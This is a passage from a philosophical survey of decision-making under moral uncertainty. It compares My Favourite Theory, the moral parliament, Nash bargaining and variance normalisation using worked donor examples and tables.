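The rule never compares amounts of value across theories, so it avoids the problem with the chicken. Gustafsson and Torpman also argue that it gives consistent choices over time. They hold that its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to compare values across theories or face moral versions of a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off. Gustafsson (2022) later examined sequences of choices that cause problems for My Favourite Theory.

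*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example that shows what the rule leaves out. Kira is choosing her dinner and has some credence in each of four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism that differ over whose welfare counts: humans only, all vertebrates, or all animals, including clams. The fourth forbids eating pork.

| | Humans only (40%) | Vertebrates (30%) | All animals (10%) | No pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
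|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 30% |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should order the pork pie, although she is 60% confident that this is wrong. Under a related rule, My Favourite Option, she should order the linguine, the dish most likely to be permissible. Neither rule depends on how wrong each dish would be. On the humans-only view, the lentil curry is wrong only because Kira would enjoy it a little less. On the other views, some dishes involve slaughtering animals that matter morally or breaking an absolute prohibition. Newberry and Ord think MEC would probably favour the curry.

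Gustafsson and Torpman can reply that this objection assumes value can be compared across theories, which they argue against. Without such comparisons, it makes no sense to say that more is at stake for Kira on one view than on another. This reply is consistent, but it also means giving up the claim that famine relief is more important on Singer's view than on common-sense morality, a claim MacAskill and Ord found obvious.

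The verdict also depends on how finely one divides theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it. Egoism, at 10%, is then more credible than any single version of utilitarianism, at 9%, so the rule can require an act that this person is 90% sure is wrong. In the donor's case, suppose that Theory 2 has two equally probable versions, which differ only over whether we should keep promises to the dead. Each has a credence of 0.26, so Theory 1 becomes the favourite at 0.48 and the money goes to the hens, even though the donor's views about hens and health programmes haven't changed.

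Gustafsson and Torpman propose a criterion for counting theories, but MacAskill and Ord argue that it has problems of its own. My Favourite Option doesn't need such a criterion, because both versions of Theory 2 still give the same verdict on the donation and their credences still add up to 0.52. It still doesn't account for how much is at stake under each theory, however.

### A parliament of theories

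Bargaining is supposed to give each moral theory more influence on the issues that are most important under it, without needing a common scale to compare theories. In the imaginary parliament that Bostrom developed with Ord, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and delegates can trade support on one issue for support on another. Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would win on most issues but yield on those that utilitarians consider especially important. This person might give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

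Under ordinary majority voting, a group with 51% of the delegates would have no need to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore imagine that the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a large majority could then lose to a small minority, so it has a reason to offer a compromise. Unknown to the delegates, the option with the most votes always wins, so the agent never has to act on an unlucky draw. Newberry and Ord use the same device and see no problem with deceiving the delegates, since they are imaginary.

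In Kira's parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates object strongly to the pork pie, and the ten who speak for all animals also object strongly to the linguine. Few delegates would choose the lentil curry first, but none object strongly to it, and Newberry and Ord expect them to settle on it. Splitting a theory into versions does no harm here, because ten versions of utilitarianism have as many delegates between them as one version with the same total credence. A theory also gets no extra delegates for treating everything as extremely important, which gives the model some protection against fanaticism.

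But we can only "expect" this, because the model doesn't specify how the delegates bargain. Newberry and Ord admit that a full specification might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Voting can also give the agent cyclical preferences when it compares options in pairs. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

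### Nash bargaining over the donor's budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise by leaving out the voting and using a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after John Nash. It requires a disagreement point, which is what each party would get if they failed to agree. With two theories, the agent chooses the option *a* that maximises

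(CW₁(a) − d₁)^C(T₁) × (CW₂(a) − d₂)^C(T₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two theories' scores at the disagreement point. Each bracket is what a theory gains from agreement, and the exponents are the credences. Only options that leave neither theory worse off than disagreement are eligible.

Suppose the donor can divide the budget, and that the good done is proportional to the money spent. If a share *x* goes to the farm-animal campaign and the rest to the health programmes, the scores are 10x on Theory 1 and 10(1 − x) on Theory 2. Let the disagreement point be option D, leaving the money idle, which scores 0 on both. The donor then maximises

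(10x)^0.48 × (10(1 − x))^0.52

Giving everything to either side makes the product zero. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 0.48/x = 0.52/(1 − x), so x = 0.48. The campaign gets 48% of the money and the health programmes get 52%.

Under MEC the total is 0.48 × 10x + 0.52 × 10(1 − x) = 5.2 − 0.4x, which is highest when the campaign gets nothing. If we double every Theory 1 score, the total becomes 5.2 + 4.4x, and MEC gives the campaign everything. The same doubling changes the Nash product to (20x)^0.48 × (10(1 − x))^0.52, which is the old product multiplied by the constant 2^0.48, so the best split is still 48 to 52. Adding 1,000 to every Theory 1 score doesn't change the split either, because it raises d₁ by the same amount. The Nash product therefore doesn't need the exchange rate between the theories that the donor's totals depended on.

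Many people find a split like this attractive. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that some philanthropists already divide their donations roughly this way. But the Nash rule's support for the split is strange, because the rule ranks a gamble just as highly. Suppose the donor instead spins a weighted wheel that sends the whole budget to the campaign with probability 0.48 and to the health programmes with probability 0.52. The expected scores are again 4.8 and 5.2, so their product is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the wheel.

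### What happens if the theories disagree

The 48–52 split depends on treating D as the result of disagreement. For other disagreement points, as long as the answer lies between 0 and 10, the campaign's score under Theory 1 is

10x = d₁ + 0.48 × (10 − d₁ − d₂)

Each theory first receives what it would have had without an agreement, and the two then share the remainder in proportion to credence.

| If the theories fail to agree | d₁, d₂ | Campaign | Health programmes |
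|---|---|---|---|
| The money stays idle | 0, 0 | 48% | 52% |
| Each theory directs its own share | 4.8, 5.2 | 48% | 52% |
| Half goes to health, half stays idle | 0, 5 | 24% | 76% |
| Half goes to the campaign, half stays idle | 5, 0 | 74% | 26% |
| The money builds a battery-hen farm | −10, 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the farm scores −10 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2. The formula would give the campaign a slightly negative share of the budget, so the best available split gives it nothing. A party that would lose a lot if no agreement were reached has a weak bargaining position, and here the hens' side would lose so much that it gives up the whole budget.

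The disagreement point is what happens if talks break down. In a real negotiation this is a matter of fact, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options, including doing nothing and letting a lottery weighted by credence pick one theory to decide everything. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) gives each theory's representative a share of the agent's resources in proportion to credence, which suggests the second row of the table.

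Another candidate for the disagreement point gives each theory the lowest score that any available option has under it. Learning that the battery-hen farm could be built could then lead the donor to move the whole budget to the health programmes, although neither theory recommends building it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that another option beats on one theory and at least equals on the other. That removes the farm and restores the 48 to 52 split. It doesn't show that this disagreement point is better than the others, and they find none uniquely compelling. The choice of disagreement point can affect the result as much as the choice of exchange rate did under MEC.

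### Stakes, and how much to decide at once

Doubling a column doesn't change how the Nash rule splits the budget, so the rule also ignores some differences that look important. If the campaign found a way to help twice as many hens for the same money, its scores under Theory 1 would double, but it would still get 48% of the budget.

The rule does respond to stakes in another sense. A theory may treat one decision as far more important than another, and we can say this without comparing it with any other theory. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny has to make two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally divided between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing does. The scores, with utilitarianism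 first, are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

When Jenny considers both decisions together, the Nash rule selects the obvious compromise if the disagreement point gives each theory its lowest score among the options worth considering. The compromise is to let two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk. If she takes the decisions one at a time, she must toss a fair coin for each under the rule. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected score is 0 on both theories, although she could have had 9 on both.

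Newberry and Ord find the same problem in the parliament. Delegates who meet separately for each decision can't give way on a minor issue in return for support on a major one. If they meet once to decide everything the agent will ever do, they can make every worthwhile trade, but nobody could work out what they would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. MEC avoids this problem when the issues are independent, because the expected scores for separate decisions add up.

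Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of Jenny's problem and the indifference between splitting the money and spinning the wheel. They think the best argument against this conclusion is that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism.

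## Whether moral theories share a common scale

MEC needs an exchange rate between theories, though Nash bargaining does not, and the donor's choice can be very sensitive to that rate. Doubling the Theory 1 scores made the farm-animal campaign win, but a much smaller increase would have the same effect. If we multiply those scores by k, the campaign totals 4.8k and each health programme totals 5.2, so the campaign wins at any k above about 1.08. An error of 9% in the exchange rate could therefore change the original answer.

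### Credence and scale combine into one weight

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, showed that an agent's credences and its choice of scales affect what it does only through their product. The technical note, which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about a powerful artificial agent whose goal is to do what people would have decided if they were smarter and had thought for longer. The agent won't be sure what that is, but it still has to act and decide when to look for more evidence. Fallenstein and Stiennon assume that each candidate for the right preferences satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and so can be represented by a utility function.

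Let minᵢ and maxᵢ be the lowest and highest scores on theory Tᵢ, and call the gap between them the theory's scale, sᵢ. Measuring each option's position within that gap gives a normalised score, which is 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best:

Nᵢ(a) = (CWᵢ(a) − minᵢ) / sᵢ

It follows that CWᵢ(a) = sᵢ × Nᵢ(a) + minᵢ. Putting this into the formula for expected choiceworthiness, we get

EC(a) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × sᵢ × Nᵢ(a) + Σ C(Tᵢ) × minᵢ

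The second sum is the same for every option, so we can drop it without changing the ranking. We can also divide the first sum by any positive constant, and a convenient one is the total of all the products C(Tⱼ) × sⱼ. MEC therefore selects the option with the highest value of

Σ Lᵢ × Nᵢ(a), where Lᵢ = C(Tᵢ) × sᵢ / Σ C(Tⱼ) × sⱼ

Fallenstein and Stiennon call Lᵢ the theory's loudness. An agent acts as if every theory had a scale of 1 and a weight equal to that theory's loudness, whatever credences and scales the agent starts with. A theory on which all options are equally good has a scale of zero, so its loudness is also zero.

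For the donor, both scales are 10, and Theory 1's loudness is 4.8 / (4.8 + 5.2) = 0.48. Doubling its scores raises this to 9.6 / (9.6 + 5.2), or about 0.65. Other combinations of credence and scale give the same figure:

| | Credence in Theory 1 | Scale of Theory 1 | Scale of Theory 2 | Loudness of Theory 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original donor | 0.48 | 10 | 10 | 0.48 | Health programme |
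| Theory 1 doubled | 0.48 | 20 | 10 | 0.65 | Campaign |
| More confident donor | 0.65 | 10 | 10 | 0.65 | Campaign |
| Doubtful donor, high stakes | 0.10 | 166 | 10 | 0.65 | Campaign |

The last three donors would act alike in every situation if they agree about what evidence to expect if each theory is true. Nobody could tell from their choices which of them finds Theory 1 probable and which merely thinks a lot is at stake if it is true.

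The exchange rate also affects how much moral inquiry is worth. If Theory 1's scores are doubled, the donor could spend about 35% of the gift on learning the truth, down from 48%, because the campaign is already a much better bet.

### Why loudness is not a probability

Loudnesses add up to one and change with evidence as credences do. If the donor hears an argument that is twice as likely to seem convincing if Theory 1 is true as if Theory 2 is, the odds on Theory 1 against Theory 2 double, and so does the ratio of their loudnesses. This makes it easy to read 0.65 as the donor's real degree of belief.

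However, the figure depends on how we normalise. Suppose we measure each theory's scale from the average of the four options to the best, instead of from the worst to the best. This distance is 7.5 on Theory 1 and 5 on Theory 2. With the original scores, Theory 1's loudness is now 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.6), or 0.58, which makes it the louder theory instead of the quieter one, although the donor's beliefs and choices haven't changed. The health programmes still come out ahead, because the normalised scores have changed too.

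More evidence about how Theory 1 ranks options would not fix its scale. We could ask a defender of the theory how the campaign compares with any gamble, and every answer would fit the doubled scores as well as the original ones. Fallenstein and Stiennon find the problem most acute when one agent tries to learn another's utility function. The learner may find out which of two sets of preferences the other agent has, but it has no standard grounds for thinking that those preferences would be twice as strong on one hypothesis as on the other.

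Fallenstein and Stiennon accept that we have intuitions about probabilities, but they doubt that we always have intuitions about how strong one theory's preferences are compared with another's. We could settle our credences in the theories first and then look for the scales, but if the choice of scales is partly arbitrary, each theory's influence on the decision will be too, however carefully we chose the credences.

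### Anchoring the scale where theories agree

If preferences alone can't supply the scale, the natural alternative is something the theories agree on, like the value that both of Susan's views put on Anne's welfare. MacAskill and colleagues note that we also compare moral outlooks in everyday talk. For example, it makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big companies was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic can answer that such remarks only describe where stealing falls in Laura's ranking of wrongs. But then it would be hard to explain why a modest chance of a grave wrong seems to outweigh a larger chance of a slight one, as it does for someone unsure about eating chicken.

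A point of agreement between theories is less useful when there are several such points and they imply different exchange rates. In an example from Hedden that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, so total happiness would double. The table shows how probable total utilitarianism must be, relative to average utilitarianism, before MEC favours the policy.

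| What we treat as equally important on both theories | Credence in the total view needed |
|---|---|
| One unit of total happiness and one unit of average happiness | about 1 in 12 billion |
| A small gain for each of the original 6 billion people | one third |
| A small gain for each of the later 24 billion people | two thirds |

The top row equates two numbers only because both are called one unit, and Hedden thinks its verdict is crazy. The other rows rest on real agreement, since both theories favour making everyone in a fixed population happier. Yet those rows lead to opposite choices for anyone whose credence in the total view is one half. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point about the pleasure of a cup of tea, which raises average happiness less in a larger population. To use that pleasure to set a common scale, we would have to choose a population size, and they see no non-arbitrary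 way to choose one.

Sepielli once proposed an exact test for comparing theories. If two theories agree on how the gap in value between options A and B compares with the gap between B and C, we should treat the gap between A and B as equal on both. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions, because it can give the same two theories different exchange rates. They compare utilitarianism with a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length. On prioritarian theories, benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose Annie and Betty are 16, and saving either would give her nine more years. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, so the test applies. Each rescue is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory, so the exchange rate is 9 to 1. If Annie and Betty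 are 64 instead, each rescue is worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the rate is nearly 17 to 1. Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

Tarsney looks for agreement about kinds of reasons instead. If one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, then other things being equal we should assume that beauty counts equally on both. MacAskill and colleagues test this with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each value stays constant across the theories, one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney can avoid this contradiction because he requires anyone with such beliefs to have an explanation of why one of the values changes between theories. MacAskill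 and colleagues object that a sceptic about comparisons between theories never agreed that the values should be constant.

Agreement can also come through an intermediate theory. Abel, another of their characters, is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he is sure how they would trade off if both did. He can use that rate to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only achievement. Someone who thinks pleasure and achievement would be incomparable even if both had value can't do this. A donor with some credence in a view on which hens and people both matter could use Abel's method if that view implied a definite rate between them.

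### A universal scale and amplified theories

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that agreement between moral theories doesn't ground comparisons of choiceworthiness between them. They propose that choiceworthiness is a quantity like mass. On one account of mass, the basic facts are relations, such as one object being heavier than another. On a rival account, absolutism, each object has its own mass and the relations follow from it. An absolutist can make sense of a universe just like ours except that everything is twice as massive, even though all the mass relations would be the same.

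Absolutism about choiceworthiness would solve the donor's problem in principle. On this view, funding the campaign has a definite degree of choiceworthiness if Theory 1 is true, and funding a health programme has one if Theory 2 is true. The exchange rate depends on how these degrees compare, even if nobody knows how they do.

This account also allows for amplified theories, which agree with another theory about every choice but put more at stake. Suppose a woman thinks her family's welfare matters ten times as much as a stranger's, and then comes to believe that everyone's matters equally. She might decide that family ties add no value, so her relatives count for 1, like strangers. Or she might decide that she stands in a kind of family relation to everyone, so strangers count for 10, like her relatives. The two resulting theories, which MacAskill and colleagues call Benthamite and kinship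 utilitarianism, rank all options and gambles identically.

Yet the Benthamite and kinship versions of utilitarianism can lead to different choices under uncertainty. Suppose someone has 20% credence in utilitarianism and 80% in a theory on which breaking a certain promise is wrong by 2 units. Breaking it would bring a stranger one unit of welfare. The case for keeping the promise has a weight of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. On the Benthamite version, the stranger's gain counts for 1, so the case for breaking the promise has a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and she should keep it. On the kinship version, the gain counts for 10, so the case for breaking the promise has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and she should break it.

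MacAskill and colleagues think the difference is real because the two theories give different explanations. On the Benthamite view, the only reason to save a stranger's life is the welfare it would preserve. On the kinship view, the relationship provides a second reason. Disappointment that one's family matters less than one thought would fit the first view, and a new sense of connection with strangers would fit the second. These differences make it plausible that someone could be unsure between the two theories. They are weaker evidence that the theories' stakes differ in size, because a theory with two reasons for an act could give each half as much weight.

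Under this proposal, the donor should divide the 0.48 credence among versions of Theory 1 with different stakes, rather than look for an exchange rate between Theory 1 and Theory 2. If half of it goes to the original version and half to one with doubled scores, the campaign totals 0.24 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 = 7.2 and wins. MacAskill and colleagues would settle these credences using intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments, as is usual in ethics. They also recommend changing one's beliefs no more than the new arguments require. Someone who became a utilitarian because the theory is simple should favour the Benthamite version, while someone who came to think it arbitrary which people are her relatives should favour the kinship version.

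This advice is hard to apply when the donor has never held a view that connects the two theories. It also gives the amplified versions a great deal of influence. In the chicken example, a person with 10% credence that humans and animals matter equally and 90% in ordinary morality should avoid the chicken even if only about a twelfth of that 10% goes to the version that raises the value of animals instead of lowering that of humans. If amplification has no upper limit, the total may not be finite. For example, if someone halves her credence each time the stakes double, each of the infinitely many versions adds the same amount to the sum.

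The account also makes substantial metaphysical assumptions, namely that moral realism is true and that there are moral properties that come in absolute amounts. MacAskill and colleagues accept that a theory tied to a different view of moral quantities may remain incomparable with the rest. Tarsney raised a further puzzle. Two people might have the same credences, except that every theory one of them considers is an amplified version of the other's. It then seems that each of us must pick one among infinitely many sets of credences, and will almost certainly pick wrongly. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the amounts of choiceworthiness in the actual world help to determine which amounts our beliefs are about.

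The comparison with mass helps more with understanding the exchange rate between moral theories than with finding it. Physicists who disagree about an object's mass can weigh it against a standard on a balance, but no similar instrument compares a duty to hens under one theory with a duty to people under another.

### Hypotheses about value instead of theories

Jennifer Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) takes a different approach. On her view, an agent needn't divide its credence among moral theories at all. It can divide it directly among hypotheses about how choiceworthy an option really is, and then take the average:

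E(a) = Σ λ × C(the true choiceworthiness of *a* is λ)

The donor would have a credence of 0.48 that the campaign is worth 10 and 0.52 that it is worth 0. These are two guesses about one quantity, so there seems to be no need to compare theories.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that the average makes sense once the agent has credences of this kind, but asks how anyone could justifiably arrive at them. In his example, a man wondering whether he may eat fish reads a blog on which Peter Singer recommends maximising one function, then finds an old manuscript in which the philosopher W. D. Ross recommends another. Although the man is thinking about functions rather than theories, he has no reason to suppose that the two functions are measured in the same unit, so he still needs an exchange rate between them.

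Aboodi's character Inti is better placed, because her doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. Animal suffering seems to her to hardly matter compared with human concerns, but she suspects that this is prejudice. Trusting the intuition, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. Then she keeps the same unit and supposes that the intuition is wrong. Avoiding the fish still scores −1, since missing it is just as frustrating, but eating it now scores −6. With equal credences, the expected value is −2.5 for eating and −1 for avoiding, so she doesn't eat the fish.

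Inti defines both hypotheses herself, so she also sets the exchange rate between them. The rate doesn't have to be exact, because the fish would become the better choice only if the scores under the hypothesis that animals hardly matter were more than 2.5 times as large.

Aboodi adds that nothing changes if Inti calls her two hypotheses theories. The shared unit is what helps her, so avoiding whole theories doesn't remove the problem. His proposal works best for a person weighing her own reactions and worst for one who defers to experts or peers. The man with the blog and the manuscript could get better at interpreting both philosophers without getting any closer to a common unit.

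### Using the agent's own desires

Another way to get a single scale is to take the numbers from the agent. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that MEC relies on the wrong question. Instead of asking how much value a theory gives to an option, we should ask how much the agent would desire the option, supposing that the theory is true. The agent should then maximise

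ED(a) = Σ C(Tᵢ) × d(a | Tᵢ)

where d(a | Tᵢ) is the strength of that desire. It reflects morality, self-interest and anything else the agent cares about.

In Makins's example, a lottery winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory and 60% in one that favours family. On the impartial theory, giving the money to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving it to relatives scores 10. On the family theory, the scores are 40 and 60. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) favours the charity by 424 to 40. But the winner's desires may not match the impartial theory's scores. Suppose that, if that theory were true, he would desire the gift to charity at 60 and the gift to his relatives at 40, and that his desires on the family theory match its scores. The totals are then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48 for the charity and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52 for the relatives.

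The proposal works only if we can compare desires across suppositions. The decision theorist Richard Bradley denies that we can, because he treats a supposition as the standpoint from which we evaluate things, not as part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we easily compare beliefs this way. For example, we can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. The analogy is imperfect, since probabilities run from 0 to 1 under every supposition, while desires have no such common limits. Makins relies instead on the idea that strength of desire is a real psychological quantity. If desire consisted only of preferences over gambles, the scale problem would return.

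The rule is also limited in what it can establish, because Makins offers it as an account of instrumental rationality, which is about how well an agent pursues its own ends. A person who would care little about the poor even if Singer were right can keep her money without being irrational in this sense. Makins accepts this, but says we can still criticise her morally. Still, a person can learn from the rule only how much weight she would give the hens, not how much weight morality itself gives them. The designer of an artificial agent would likewise have to specify how strongly it should desire each option on each theory, which amounts to choosing the loudnesses directly.

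### Theories that supply no numbers

The theories discussed so far all have a utility function, even if its unit is arbitrary, but some moral outlooks don't have one. As Makins points out, the Ten Commandments forbid lying and coveting without assigning a value to either or ranking one above the other. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* treats the choice of unit as the easy problem and theories that only rank options as the hard one. A ranking doesn't include how much better one option is than another, so it can't be averaged with other theories' utilities.

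If a moral theory only ranks options, we could invent numbers for how much better one option is than another. The Borda rule, for example, scores options by their place in the ranking. Suppose the options are to give $5,000 to a malaria charity, to give $4,999, and to bomb a school. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would make the bombing worse than the smaller gift by exactly as much as the smaller gift is worse than the larger. A theory that only ranks the three doesn't imply this. But it also doesn't imply that the bombing is far worse than either gift, which is obviously true, and *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests for this reason that it may never be rational to give such a theory any credence. Most theories that look like mere rankings may contain rough information about how much better one option is than another.

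The article represents such rough information by a set of scoring functions instead of one, just as Chile's latitude is best given as a range. A theory that only ranks options corresponds to the set of all functions that respect its ranking. Suppose that Theory 1 ranks the campaign above the donor's other three options, which are tied, and gives no further information. The campaign's lead could then be any positive number g, and its total is 0.48g, which beats the health programmes' 5.2 only if g is above about 10.8. A rule that forbids only options that lose on every admissible function allows the donor to fund either the campaign or a health programme. It rules out leaving the money idle, which ties with the health programmes on Theory 1 and is worse on Theory 2. If Theory 1 also implied that the lead was between 12 and 30, the campaign would win on every admissible function, so even a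 wide range can be enough to settle the choice once the theories share a unit.

Makins's rule avoids the difficulty in another way. A man deciding whether to be honest about a friend's terrible singing can suppose that lying is absolutely forbidden, then consider how much he would want to tell the truth. This gives him a number even though the prohibition itself doesn't supply one. But the number measures how much the prohibition would motivate him, which a believer in absolute prohibitions would distinguish from how wrong it is to lie.

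### When the problem is special to morality

Ordinary factual uncertainty avoids the scale problem because the same utility function applies whichever hypothesis is true. Jill doesn't know which drug is fatal, but her patient's death counts as −100 either way. Moral uncertainty avoids the problem in the same way if the moral views differ on one question and leave the agent's other values in place, as Susan's do, or if the agent builds all its hypotheses using a single unit of value, as Inti does.

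The problem also arises outside morality. Fallenstein and Stiennon find it in uncertainty about what another agent wants, which is an empirical question. A man buying a present may not know whether his friend loves opera and is bored by football, or the reverse. He could learn which is true from her past choices, but not whether she would enjoy opera more in the first case than football in the second. The problem is therefore one of uncertainty about what is valuable, and to whom. It is most serious in morality because moral theories can differ about everything that matters, and because some of them don't assign numerical values that could be converted to a common scale.

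Even then, an agent doesn't always need the exchange rate. Suppose someone denies that Susan's two views share a unit, and multiplies every score on the view that counts Charlotte's welfare in full by k. Splitting the vial is still the best choice for any k between 1/48 and 24.5, a more than thousandfold range, because it is nearly the best option on both views. The donor, by contrast, has no option that does well on both theories.

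## Normalisation: giving each theory an equal say

The donor has to do something with the money, even if nobody can say how many points on Theory 1 equal one point on Theory 2. One option is to set the exchange rate by a rule that favours neither theory. The agent rescales the theories' scores to have the same spread, then takes the credence-weighted sum as before. The aim is to give theories with equal credence equal influence over what the agent does.

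Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in his 2000 book. He would treat the best available option in any decision as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. He compared this to an election, in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. He also pointed out that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly.

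MacAskill and colleagues agree that we can't use fairness to work out how much is at stake under a theory. They still think equal say is a good principle when there is no fact about how two theories compare, because other exchange rates would favour one side. For example, if we equated total and average utilitarianism in a world of one person, the total view would settle almost every real question about population, and if we equated them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view would.

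### Equal range and equal variance

Lockhart's rule divides each theory's scores by their range, the gap between the highest and the lowest. This gives the normalised scores from the definition of loudness, where a theory's worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to divide by the standard deviation, which makes the variance of every theory equal. If μᵢ is the average score on theory Tᵢ and there are n options,

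Zᵢ(a) = (CWᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ, where σᵢ² = (1/n) × Σ (CWᵢ(a) − μᵢ)²

Statisticians call these z-scores and use them to compare quantities with no common unit. Under either rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of normalised scores. A theory that ranks all options as equal keeps its original scores, since normalising them would mean dividing by zero.

For the donor, both theories have a range of 10, and after normalisation each theory's influence on the decision equals its credence. The farm-animal campaign (A) gets 0.48, each health programme (B and C) gets 0.52, and leaving the money idle (D) gets 0, so the money goes to a health programme.

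Equal variance gives a different answer. The Theory 1 scores are 10, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 2.5 and their standard deviation is √((7.5² + 3 × 2.5²) / 4), or about 4.33. The Theory 2 scores are 0, 10, 10 and 0, so their average and standard deviation are both 5.

| | Theory 1, normalised | Theory 2, normalised | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: farm-animal campaign | 1.73 | −1 | 0.31 |
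| B: health programme | −0.58 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C: health programme | −0.58 | 1 | 0.24 |
| D: leave it idle | −0.58 | −1 | −0.80 |

The campaign now wins by about 0.07, although neither the donor's credences nor the theories have changed. Theory 1 has one good option and Theory 2 has two, so the gap between good and bad options is 2.31 standard deviations for Theory 1 and 2 for Theory 2. The larger gap is just enough to make up for Theory 1's lower credence.

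### The case for variance

MacAskill devoted a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), to this approach, which he called "variance voting". The main arguments for it come from his work with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, which the 2020 book sets out.

One argument starts with a case where equal range gives the wrong answer. A woman has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than saving 10 billion lives or worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She can save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. If we equalise the theories' ranges over all possible options, lying is as bad on the first theory as the agony of 10 billion people is on the second. She should then tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolute prohibition were one in a hundred million.

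Normalising by variance reduces this effect. The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale, so its standard deviation is a large part of its range. Most utilitarian scores lie close together, with a few extreme ones far away, so their standard deviation is a much smaller part of their range. Equalising the standard deviations therefore shrinks the absolutist theory's range relative to the utilitarian theory's.

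But it may not shrink enough. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, so its range is two standard deviations, and the lie would save four people. The woman should lie only if 0.99 × 4 is greater than 0.01 × 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores in lives. So σ must be below about 200 lives. If just one option in a trillion would save 10 billion lives, σ would be at least about 10,000 lives. Whether equal variance gives the right answer here depends on how common the extreme options are.

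Equalising variance works better than Sepielli's alternative of equalising the gap between the average and the best option. Suppose almost every option is nearly ideal on one theory and a few are terrible, while a second theory is its mirror image, with every score reversed. It is hard to see why either should have more influence. But the gap between average and best is small on the first theory and large on the second, so equalising it would stretch the first theory's scores relative to the second's and give the first more influence. Equalising either range or variance treats the two theories alike.

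MacAskill and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on any decision, so we might measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such uniform theory. We can treat the donor's four scores on Theory 1 as the coordinates of a point, (10, 0, 0, 0). The nearest uniform point is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), at a distance of √75, or about 8.66. For Theory 2, the distance is 10. Dividing both distances by 2, the square root of the number of options, gives the standard deviations, 4.33 and 5, so theories with equal distances also have equal variances.

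This makes "equal say" precise, but it assumes that straight-line distance is the right measure of influence. If we instead measure the distance between two theories by the largest gap between their scores for any single option, the nearest uniform theory gives every option the score halfway between the original theory's best and worst. The distance to it is half the range, so the same argument then supports Lockhart's rule.

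The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one person's vote will decide an election if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent will divide its credence among theories, and we slightly raise its credence in one of them. On average, the agent's choice will then do better by that theory's normalised scores. Cotton-Barratt proved that equal variance is the only normalisation that makes this expected gain the same for every theory. This argument is more closely tied to influence on decisions, but it assumes complete uncertainty about the credences, and the donor already knows that they are 0.48 and 0.52.

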